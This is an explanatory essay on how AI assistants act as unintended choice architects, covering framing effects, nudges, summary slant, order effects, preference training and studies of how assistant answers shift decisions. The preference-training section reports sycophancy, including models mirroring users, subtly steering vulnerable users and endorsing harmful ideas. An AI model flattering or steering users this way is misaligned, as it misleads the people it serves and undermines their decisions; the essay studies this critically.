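# AI assistants as unintended choice architects and the ethics of their nudges

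## What is a choice architect, and how can an assistant be one without anyone intending it?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People consult assistants about decisions such as whether to accept a job, which insurance to buy, or how to treat an illness. Any answer puts one option first, leaves others out, and words the facts in one way when another would have been just as accurate. Psychologists have known for decades that such details can change what people choose. Assistants therefore influence decisions, in many cases without anyone at the companies behind them having planned it. The ethical debate is about whether this influence can amount to manipulation, whether it can wrong people even when it doesn't, and who should be held responsible for it.

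### The vocabulary of nudging

Most of the terms in this debate come from *Nudge* (2008, revised 2021), by the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person who has to choose, including their order, their wording, and what is left out. A choice architect is whoever or whatever determines that presentation. The book opens with an imaginary director of school cafeterias who finds that children eat more or less of a food depending on where it is placed in the line. She can't avoid influencing what they eat, because the food has to go somewhere. A random order would still influence them, and children at the unlucky schools would eat worse. She also can't just serve what the children would have picked "on their own", because what they pick depends on the order.

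A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because a ban removes an option. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Their definition doesn't require the architect to intend the effect, and they accept that some nudges are accidents. For example, an employer may pay staff every two weeks instead of monthly for bookkeeping reasons, then find that they save more because twice a year a third payday falls in a month with the usual bills.

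Most choice architects probably take on the role by accident. The chapter *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) lists doctors who describe treatments to patients and parents who explain school options to a teenager among the many people who hold the role, "most without realizing it".

The best-known kind of nudge is the default, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Many people stay with it out of inertia and because they read it as a hint about what is normal or recommended. According to Thaler and Sunstein, switching a scheme from opt-in to opt-out can often raise participation by 25 percent, and sometimes by much more. A conversation with an assistant seldom has a default in this strict sense, since a patient who reads an answer and does nothing gets no treatment. But readers can take the same hint from an answer that presents one option as the ordinary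 one. When an assistant acts for the user, such as by booking a flight, it needs real defaults for everything the user didn't specify.

### Ninety alive, ten dead

A framing effect is a change in decisions that comes from describing the same facts differently. The classic medical demonstration is by McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read the outcomes as chances of living, others as chances of dying. Out of every 100 people treated, the figures were these:

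| | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Radiation, survival wording | Radiation, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 90 alive | 10 dead | 100 alive | 0 dead |
| After one year | 68 alive | 32 dead | 77 alive | 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive | 66 dead | 22 alive | 78 dead |

Surgery is riskier than radiation at first but better after five years. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival wording preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients. The overall gap in the original study was somewhat smaller, with 75% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording. The two reports probably differ because the experiment also varied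 other things, such as whether respondents knew the names of the treatments.

Theories of rational choice assume that two descriptions a person would, on reflection, recognise as the same problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman call this assumption invariance, and they explain why it fails by how people value outcomes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a change counts for more the closer it is to that point. A fall in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% therefore feels larger than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%, although the two changes are equivalent. People could protect themselves by translating every description into one standard form before choosing, but they do not do this spontaneously.

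A good part of the famous result from this experiment may come from a misreading of cumulative numbers. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and got an even larger effect, with 81.3% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20.0% under the mortality wording. But some students complained about the arithmetic. They had added the deaths together (10 plus 32 plus 66 makes 108, out of 100 patients) when each figure already included the one before. In a second study, Macchi and Zulato rewrote the mortality version to give only the additional deaths in each period. The effect vanished, with 73.3% choosing surgery under one wording and 71.1% under the other.

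Even a single figure, with nothing to add up, can mislead. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, draws on experiments by the psychologist David Mandel, who used a choice between two programmes against a disease outbreak. When the description gave only the number of deaths, 64% of participants said they had read it as "at least" that many, and 30% as exactly that many. When Mandel added the word "exactly", most people chose consistently across the two wordings. Yeo acknowledges that other researchers have failed to replicate this, so it is hard to know how much of framing it explains. But it gives some reason to question whether different wordings convey "the same facts". "Ninety survive" and "ten die" are arithmetically equivalent, but a patient may understand them differently. If the wording works by giving people a false picture of the odds, Yeo doubts that it counts as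 a nudge at all.

### Machines that select, and machines that write

None of these definitions requires the architect to be a person. Some writers on automated nudging argue that choice architecture comes down to selection, which a machine can do. On their account, the architect has an objective, a set of outcomes to steer people towards, and a set of designs for doing so, such as a default, a framing or an appeal to what other people do. The architect picks the design it expects to serve the objective best, given how people will respond. Humans may still have to invent the designs, but a computer can then choose among them. These writers call a system that both chooses a design and puts it into effect an autonomous choice architect.

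Recommender feeds fit this description well. In the mid-2010s, Facebook's News Feed picked around 300 posts a day for a typical user from some 1,500 candidates. The candidates formed a list, the objective was user behaviour, such as clicks or time on the site, and the system could measure that behaviour and adjust. The account also covers cases where no human understands the individual decisions. Suppose a restaurant company lets a learning system compose a separate digital menu for every customer to maximise long-run profit. Nobody at the company can explain why one customer sees the steak first and another the soup, but the company set the goal, and the system chose each menu because it predicted that the menu would serve that goal.

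An assistant's developer, the company that trains the underlying model, first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. The model learns facts this way, along with habits of presentation, such as how medical articles usually report the results of surgery. The developer then adjusts the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing text. Much of this work is preference training, in which people or another model compare alternative answers and mark the better one, and the developer shifts the assistant towards answers that earn higher ratings. Raters usually assess the answer, not anything the reader does afterwards. They also rate the answer as a whole, so a turn of phrase can survive because the answers that contained it were good in other respects. Finally, a deployer, the company that builds the model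 into a product, may add its own standing instructions.

The selection account fits AI assistants less well. An assistant composes its answer piece by piece from an open-ended range of possible sentences, rather than picking from a list of finished designs. More importantly, it usually has no objective about what the user chooses. A feed that promotes a video exists to get people to watch videos, but an assistant that compares two treatments has typically had no training signal that depends on which treatment the patient takes.

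A defender of the account could reply that the assistant does select, because every possible answer is a design and the expected rating is the objective. That is fair up to a point, but J then measures how much people like the text and does not include the patient's decision, so any push towards one treatment is a side effect. Proponents of the selection account say they know of no conscious nudge without an objective behind it. They may well be right, but the employer's pay schedule was not a conscious nudge.

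So it seems better to keep the broad definition, under which an assistant is a choice architect whenever it determines how someone's options appear, whatever it was built to achieve. Other recent work similarly defines influence by its results. Frey and Ethayarajh's *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which studies nudges aimed at AI agents instead of people, explicitly allows for nudges that arise from incidental changes. *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post on online persuasion, argues that well-meaning people who drift into manipulation through automated systems are a newer problem than the familiar one of fraudsters with better tools.

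### One answer with three histories

A patient with a serious heart condition asks an assistant to compare an operation with drug treatment. The assistant describes the operation first and says that "90 of 100 patients survive", when it could have said that "10 of 100 die". Every figure is correct, and the patient can still choose either treatment or ask for more information. Thaler and Sunstein explain framing with a similar case, in which a doctor describes heart surgery either by how many patients are alive after five years or by how many are dead. They expect most people to find the first description comforting and the second alarming. We will assume that the assistant's answer likewise makes this patient somewhat more likely to choose the operation.

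Now suppose that the same answer, word for word, could have come about in any of three ways.

*Intended steering.* The deployer, a company that runs surgical clinics, wants more patients to book operations, so it has instructed the assistant to mention operations first and to describe their results in terms of survival. A developer who chose the wording to persuade patients to have the operation would also be steering them intentionally, even if the developer sincerely believed it was the better treatment.

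*Trained-in influence.* Nobody gave any such instruction. During preference training, though, the people who compared answers about surgery found the hopeful wording reassuring and rated it higher, and over many comparisons the assistant acquired the habit. Although no one planned it, the habit survived because of its effect on people. It made the raters feel better about the answer but didn't necessarily lead them to choose surgery, which they probably weren't facing anyway. The influence on the patient's decision comes along with the reassurance.

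*By-product influence.* Here too, no one instructed the assistant, and the raters would have scored the answer just as highly if it had given the number of deaths. The assistant puts the operation first and reports survival because most of the medical texts it learned from were written that way, perhaps only by convention. The wording affects the patient, but its effect on people played no part in producing it.

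One way to distinguish trained-in from by-product influence is to imagine that the wording had no effect on anyone who read it. Nothing would then have reinforced the trained-in habit, and training would have been as likely to produce some other phrasing, but the by-product habit would be unchanged. Real habits may be mixtures, such as a convention from medical writing that raters then happened to like, and it takes evidence to determine which history a given phrase has. The patient cannot tell, because all three histories produce the same sentences.

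If what matters is what happens to the patient, the three versions are morally equivalent, since the words are identical and so is their likely effect. Yet many people will feel that the clinic company has done something to the patient that a convention in medical writing has not. They may be responding to a real moral difference in the influence itself, or only to a difference in how much blame is deserved. Blame is a separate matter, because a patient could be owed a better answer even if nobody deserves blame for the one they got.

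Responsibility is harder to assign in the two unplanned versions than in the one where the clinic company gave the instruction and can answer for it. The trained-in habit came from raters, who only said which answers they liked, and from the developer, who asked them and used their replies to build the assistant. The by-product habit came from the work of thousands of medical authors who never wrote for this patient. Writers who hold that humans stay responsible for automated nudges point to the people who set the system's objective, but here nobody set an objective about the patient's treatment. The developer did decide what to train on, what to reward and what to test before release, and could have checked how the assistant words surgical risks. Whether that makes the developer answerable for a framing it never noticed depends partly on how foreseeable such framings are.

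## How do framings nobody chose get into an assistant's answers?

Some unplanned framings are fairly easy to foresee because they follow from how an assistant handles its material. A summary has to leave things out (compression). Items near the top of a document or list tend to get more weight (order). Developers reward wording that raters like (preference training). An assistant that works from a leaflet or web page can take over its slant (pass-through). One answer may combine all four, but some lead mainly to trained-in influence and others to by-product influence, so it helps to discuss them separately.

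### Compression

Suppose the heart patient uploads a forty-page guideline and asks for one paragraph about the operation. If the assistant keeps the survival rate and drops the pages on complications, everything it writes is true, but the operation looks safer than it did in the guideline.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a real customer's long review of a Samsung tablet. The review praised the tablet's price, speed, looks and apps before explaining that it had too little storage and that the customer was returning it. The summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, kept two of the merits and most of the complaints. The review was neutral overall, but the summary was negative.

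To find out how often this happens, Alessa and colleagues had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction is the share of cases in which the two labels differ:

φ = (1/n) Σ 1[label of source i ≠ label of summary i]

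Here n is the number of texts, and the bracket is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. The average φ across the four models and both datasets was 21.86%.

Later accounts give a higher figure. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports 26.42%, and UC San Diego's article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports 26.5%. After a reviewer asked why they had left out newer models, Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, and these raised the average from 21.86% across the original eight results to 26.42% across all twelve. The table also gives the primacy score, which measures how often a summary leans towards the start of its source.

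| Model | Framing changed, product reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Primacy score, product reviews | Primacy score, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (added later) | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
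| Gemma-3-27B (added later) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

All six models are far behind the assistants people use in late 2026. The two newest preserved tone less faithfully than most of the others, so we can't assume that better models will preserve it more faithfully.

The changes in tone look more like a loss of feeling than a push towards buying. Among the original four models, the most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral, occurring in 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries for three models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. Roughly two-thirds or more of all the changes in reviews ended at neutral. In the interviews, tone moved in both directions between neutral and negative.

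The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time in a check on 500 reviews. If it mislabeled sources and summaries independently at the same 8% rate, about 15% of pairs would get different labels without any change in tone, close to the result for three of the models on product reviews. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a review and its summary share most of their content, but some of the measured change is likely noise. The preprint also describes the Amazon reviews as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest. Long reviews need more cutting and are more likely to mix praise with complaint, so the rate for ordinary reviews may be lower.

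One reviewer raised the more basic objection that people who write summaries also choose what to emphasise, and the study had no human summaries for comparison. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) includes that comparison. It examines 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, and counts a summary as framed if it presents the story through an identifiable interpretation. For example, a human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while one system wrote that South Africa "has been hit by a growing scandal". A panel of three language models labelled the summaries, and Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for its error rates using 320 summaries labelled by experts.

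On this measure, people also used framing, in 31% of summaries about health and science and about 53% of those about politics. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rate even in health and science, but models with extra training on the human-written summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower. So the amount of slant seems to depend on what the model has learned to imitate, even though any one-sentence summary must omit nearly everything. The models in this study belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and neither this study nor the one by Alessa and colleagues covers the strongest models of late 2026.

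A change in tone matters ethically only if it can change decisions. Alessa and colleagues tested this by asking 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Some read the original reviews, and others read summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Participants said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. The published abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. Participants who read a summary were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

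UC San Diego explains that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in framing. Each of the four original models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one in only about 4% of its product-review summaries. The experiment therefore shows that a summary that gets the tone badly wrong can change what people say they would buy. It doesn't show that summaries raise purchases by close to 32 points on average, and the much more common shift from positive to neutral might well lower purchases.

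Compression can also favour some sources over others. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) studies the summaries that Amazon has shown above customer reviews since August 2023. By their account, Amazon's software first extracts the themes that reviews mention most often, then assesses the tone of only the reviews that mention them. A small language model writes up the result. A customer who describes an unusual problem may therefore have no effect on the summary.

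This procedure happens to suit sellers who pay for fake reviews. Paid reviewers often know little about the product, so their reviews praise its general merits and resemble one another. In Zhai and Ching's data, the average fake review mentioned 0.40 of the themes Amazon displayed for the product, while the average authentic review mentioned 0.21. Even authentic five-star reviews mentioned 0.26. Products with suspicious reviews also received more positive summaries than others on the same page of search results, after allowing for their ratings. Once the summaries appeared, the sales ranks of these products improved by about 20% relative to other products.

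The sales result is less secure than the comparison of themes. It relies on a commercial website's grades to identify suspicious products, and other things may have changed for those sellers at the same time. One check supports the explanation, at least for the tone of the summaries. Sellers usually refund fake reviewers the purchase price, so fake reviews should be rare for expensive goods. Amazon's own products, which seldom have fake reviews, get less positive summaries than other sellers' products, and this difference disappears above about $100.

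The Amazon case is a fairly clear example of by-product influence. Software that looks for common themes would favour repetitive reviews even if the summaries had no effect on shoppers. It is harder to be sure about summaries that a language model writes from start to finish. Some loss of detail is unavoidable, but raters may have preferred one way of shortening a text to another.

### Order

The primacy score in the table comes from dividing each source into thirds. Alessa and colleagues converted each third, and the summary, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then measured how similar the summary was to each part and counted the cases in which the beginning came out clearly ahead of the middle:

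ψ = (1/n) Σ 1[similarity to beginning > similarity to middle + 0.05]

The average was 5.94% for the original four models and 10.12% with the two newer ones included. The 0.05 margin is a rule of thumb, and the score ignores the final third of the source. Statistical tests confirmed that summaries resembled the beginning of the source more than the middle, although the average difference was small.

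A summary's lean towards the beginning can be reasonable, since interviews often open by introducing the guest and the subject, which a good summary would mention. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the senior reviewer handling the paper replied that summarising would then be pointless. The score is more worrying for the tablet review and others like it, where the praise comes first and the reason for returning the product comes last.

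Order has a much larger effect when an assistant acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested three recent models (gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-5.4-mini and gemini-3.8-flash) on 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each task included a list of a customer's orders or reservations, and the agent could usefully look up either the first or the last record. They ran the tasks with the list in its original order and again with it reversed, changing nothing else.

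Without instructions about what to look at first, the agents mostly opened whichever record was near the top. In the shop tasks, gpt-5.6-luna opened the record originally listed first in 96.7% of runs, and in none after the list was reversed. Across the three models and both settings, reversing the list lowered this rate by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. But when the agents had a plan specifying which record to check first, they followed it almost every time in either order.

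The experiment measured which record an agent opens first, and an agent that reads all the records may reach the same conclusion whatever the order. But if a patient asks an agent to find a hospital for the operation and it stops at the first acceptable one, the order in which a website loaded its list could determine which hospital it picks. A patient who says that complication rates matter most gives the agent the kind of priority that overrode list order in the experiment.

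By-product influence seems the more likely explanation for this habit. People who rate an agent's final answer will rarely notice which record it opened first, so they had little chance to reward the habit. An agent could also reasonably learn to start at the top from ordinary text, since newspapers put the main facts first and search engines put the best matches first. However, none of these studies tested the cause. The order of the answer itself may have a different cause, because raters see it and may prefer an answer that opens with a firm recommendation.

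### Preference training

Preference training can turn raters' slight preference for one wording into a strong tendency in the assistant's answers. In a standard version, the developer fits a scoring model to the raters' choices, so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Raters might compare two answers about heart surgery that are identical except that one says "90 of 100 patients survive" and the other says "10 of 100 die". If they pick the survival wording 55 times out of 100, that answer's score is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

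The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the optimal trade-off multiplies the odds of using the survival wording by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an assistant that used the survival wording half the time before training would use it about 88% of the time afterwards. Real training only approximates this result, but the calculation shows that even a weak preference among raters can make a phrase routine.

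The best-known product of this process is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. If raters give higher marks to answers that share their opinions, training will reward agreement. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues on models that mirror users' beliefs too closely, and work by Wen and colleagues on models that become overly persuasive when defending incorrect claims. It also mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after it endorsed plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus.

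Sycophancy changes the framing to suit the user, unlike a fixed preference for hopeful wording. A patient who writes "I'm hoping to avoid surgery" may get an answer that dwells on the operation's risks, while one who seems keen to go ahead may read mostly about survival. Each may become more confident in what they already wanted to do. According to Srivastav and colleagues, Williams and colleagues found that a model can respond appropriately to most people but subtly steer its advice when the user seems vulnerable.

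Sycophancy is the clearest case of trained-in influence. It is harder to show that preference training produced a framing in an ordinary answer, as a study of hotels illustrates. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the AI summaries for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor with 96,630 customer reviews, using VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of a text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, reaching about 0.45 for weak hotels.

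Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the gap has to be widest where the reviews are worst if almost every summary scores near the top of the scale. VADER also adds up the emotional charge of individual words, so a paragraph that lists several merits can score close to 1 even if its tone is measured. But the similarity of the summaries is still a problem, because travellers who rely on them will find it harder to tell a poor hotel from a good one.

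Quan and Shen suggest that models trained to be helpful, safe and engaging fall back on positive language when the reviews provide little detail. Training would then explain the inflation, but they didn't test this. TripAdvisor might instead have asked for a friendly tone, which would be intended steering if it wanted to encourage bookings. Or the inflation might be a by-product of a system that looks for common themes, and so picks up praise that most hotels share but misses complaints specific to one of them. The finding also fits poorly with that of Alessa and colleagues, whose models more often toned praise down. One study used summaries of single reviews and the other used summaries of many, but a general bias towards positive language should probably have appeared in both.

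A better test would give the same sources to the same model before and after preference training. If the inflation appeared only afterwards, that would be good evidence that the training caused it, especially if raters also preferred the inflated versions. None of the summary studies described here made this comparison. Outsiders usually can't make it for a commercial assistant because they have no access to the earlier version.

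### Pass-through

An assistant often works from material that someone else has framed. If the heart patient's assistant searches the web and reads on a clinic's page that 90 of 100 patients survive, it may repeat that wording. It may also judge the operation more favourably because of the wording, and pass on that judgement in a comparison that looks neutral.

Two studies suggest that framing affects models' judgements in this way. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested matched versions of Chinese news headlines and found that framing shifted judgements of how misleading or severe a story was in four independently developed families of models. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared framing with plain paraphrase, since models sometimes change their answers after any change in wording. In three small open models, value-laden descriptions disturbed decisions at rates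 of 36.3% to 47.2%, compared with 18.0% to 21.5% for paraphrases. So ordinary instability explains perhaps half of the apparent effect of framing, but not the rest.

Models can also respond more strongly than people to the standard nudges. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to reveal the contents first. One version offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it about as often as people did when it wasn't the default, and essentially 100% of the time when it was. When the game opened by suggesting a particular basket, people took it 37% of the time and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time.

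The results varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the default about as often as people did. In another version, which highlighted one prize by making information about it cheaper, only three of the eight models checked that prize first more often than people did. Following the nudge could also help. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and the weaker models earned considerably more when the game offered it than when they had to choose unaided.

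The following year, a larger study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026), again found that models were far more responsive than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighting, which improved some of their choices and worsened others. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were sometimes only as sensitive as people, but this was inconsistent and required substantial computing.

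The cause of this sensitivity is uncertain. Cherep and colleagues suggest it may be sycophancy. A model that has learned to go along with users may also go along with a suggestion on a web page, in which case its deference to the page would be trained in. But a model could equally have learned from ordinary text that a default or recommended option is usually a reasonable choice, which would make the influence a by-product. The game can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only what the models chose.

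With pass-through, a source may also have planned the influence even though the assistant's developer and deployer did not. The clinic may have chosen "90 of 100 survive" because it attracts patients, just as the sellers on Amazon paid for their fake reviews. The patient may trust the wording more than they would on the clinic's own page, because it now comes from an assistant with no operation to sell.

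## How much do these framings change what people decide?

In most experiments on this question, researchers write a slanted summary or instruct a chatbot to favour one side, then measure how much people's decisions change. These experiments show what a framing can do, but not how often assistants produce one unprompted. A few recent studies instead let an assistant answer as it normally would and look at what people do afterwards. These studies come closer to the heart patient's situation, although it is harder to tell which part of an answer made the difference.

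### Advice that nobody planted

The closest case is a trial about household budgets. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) wanted to know why people who expect prices to rise often do so little about it. They suspected that people don't know how to respond. Higher inflation might be a reason to buy a car now, pay down a mortgage, or move savings out of a bank account, and someone who can't tell which may do nothing.

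A July 2026 survey recruited about 4,000 Americans through the online platform Prolific and divided them at random into four groups. One group read about actual past inflation. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. The trial's public registration, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), lists planned sizes of 750 people for the control group, 750 for one of the other groups and 1,250 for each of the remaining two.

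People mostly asked about their own budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, though that doesn't mean everyone who talked to the assistant cut back. The conversation did little to change how uncertain people were about inflation, how they explained it, or how well they understood economic concepts.

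Gorodnichenko and Heil arranged the conversations, but they describe the advice to cut back as something they observed rather than scripted. In textbook models, expected inflation is a reason to buy sooner, because money in the bank will buy less later, so an assistant that keeps recommending thrift is choosing among several defensible answers. It may have learned the habit from personal finance writing, which is full of advice to budget, or from raters who found cautious answers responsible. The trial can't separate these explanations.

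It is also evidence about advice more than about wording. "Spend less" is an open recommendation that a person can accept or reject, whereas the heart patient may not notice that "90 of 100 survive" works as a recommendation. Plenty of good advice changes what people do without teaching them much about why, so the lack of any gain in understanding here need not be worrying. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it, in which case the assistant supplied the advice they lacked.

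Another working paper from 2026, *AI Financial Advice*, found a similar lean towards caution. The researchers asked a representative sample of people to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing, put the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated a lifetime of following the answers. People who followed the advice would hold larger savings buffers, be more likely to own diversified share funds, and reduce their exposure to shares as they aged. Economists' standard theory of lifetime saving recommends roughly the same.

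The advice also differed between men and women. About two-thirds of the gap in the recommended investment in shares came from differences in the prompts they wrote, and the rest came from the gender label. It seems very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI planned this, so it looks like an example of unintended influence. A user who sees only their own answer could not discover it. However, the simulation assumes that people follow the advice, and many won't.

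*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studies what people do with their own money. Mezzi, an American wealth management platform, introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and its data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to later trades. Investors adopted the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in adopters' portfolios with changes among investors who had not yet adopted it. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return that investors gave up by diversifying too little fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for less diversified portfolios.

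The assistant could plausibly have had the opposite effect, by making people more confident in picking stocks, or no effect, by agreeing with whatever they already planned. Baldinger planted no framing, but the investors chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they were already thinking of changing their portfolios. Mezzi may also have instructed the assistant to encourage diversification, which would make the steering intended, though probably beneficial.

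Unprompted advice doesn't always change behaviour. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants made a donation decision with real incentives after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without any discussion. Participants judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and more often gave and justified an opinion. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. So people finding an assistant convincing is weak evidence that it has changed what they do.

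### Which source comes first

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries that Amazon shows above its customer reviews. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants first read Amazon's description, then either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

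In this study, the researchers introduced the slant themselves by reversing the verdicts in real summaries and leaving the sentences otherwise intact. A camera with fast autofocus and a smooth menu, for example, became one with slow autofocus and a clunky menu. Ratings moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Wang and colleagues had predicted that summaries would outweigh reviews, but when the two disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews.

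The order of the sources mattered most, and whichever came first set people's impression of the product. Reviews read second could still overturn that impression, but a summary read second could not. This is clearer evidence about framing than the study's result for reversed summaries, because by the last stage people who saw the sources in different orders had read the same material. A reversed summary changes the alleged facts about a camera, so the shift it causes isn't a framing effect. Amazon puts the summary on top, which gives it the most influence.

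Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes had more effect on their judgments. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance", meaning that people may rely on a summary more than they realise. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the survey asked which source had helped, not which had changed people's minds. A shopper could find a summary unhelpful and still know that it put them off. But if the interpretation is right, people can't be expected to correct for a summary's slant, because they don't think the summary affected them.

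A larger experiment found modest effects from summaries in web search. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search results pages on four publicly debated health issues to 2,004 people. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. The researchers chose the stance, so this influence was deliberate too. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's responses typically vary. A negative number means a less favourable response.

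| Outcome | Benefit summary vs no summary | Harm summary vs no summary | Benefit summary, top vs middle | Harm summary, top vs middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | −0.21 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Support for policies | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Standard deviations are easier to grasp as odds. Suppose we pick one person at random from each of two groups whose answers follow a bell curve. If the groups differ by d standard deviations, the person from the higher group gives the higher answer with this probability:

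P = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. P is 50% with no effect and about 57% with an effect of 0.25, so a benefit summary changed attitudes noticeably on average, but most of the ordinary disagreement between people remained.

Harm summaries had statistically significant effects on all three outcomes, while benefit summaries had a significant effect only on attitudes. The difference between the two kinds of summary was small enough to be due to chance, so these results don't show that warnings are more powerful. Moving a summary from the middle to the top changed attitudes slightly, mainly for summaries about harms, and had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

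An assistant that answers the heart patient must emphasise something, so the gap between people who read about benefits and people who read about harms is more relevant here than a comparison with no summary. Adding the two attitude effects puts that gap at about 0.52 standard deviations, or 64% on the same scale. Benefit summaries also had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on people who trusted AI more. A patient with a new diagnosis who asks an assistant for help may well fit both descriptions.

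### Values and existing arrangements

An assistant can also present an option as an expression of something the user cares about. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. All three gave the same accurate budget information, but the researchers used hidden instructions to make one frame it in favour of lower spending, for example by stressing what the money could do for schools and healthcare, and another in favour of higher spending. The third was neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after at least six exchanges.

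Compared with people who had talked to the neutral chatbot, participants wanted lower spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts and higher spending after talking to the one that favoured increases. But one-third of conservatives resisted the first chatbot and more than half of liberals resisted the second, holding their original positions more firmly than before. Large replications in psychology have found that factual corrections rarely backfire like this. Wise and colleagues suggest that a clash of values may work differently, because listeners have no error to admit and can simply reject an unwelcome way of looking at the issue.

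A framing that pushes half its readers one way and half the other has an average effect of zero, even though it has changed many decisions. Cheung's donation result could in principle hide such a split.

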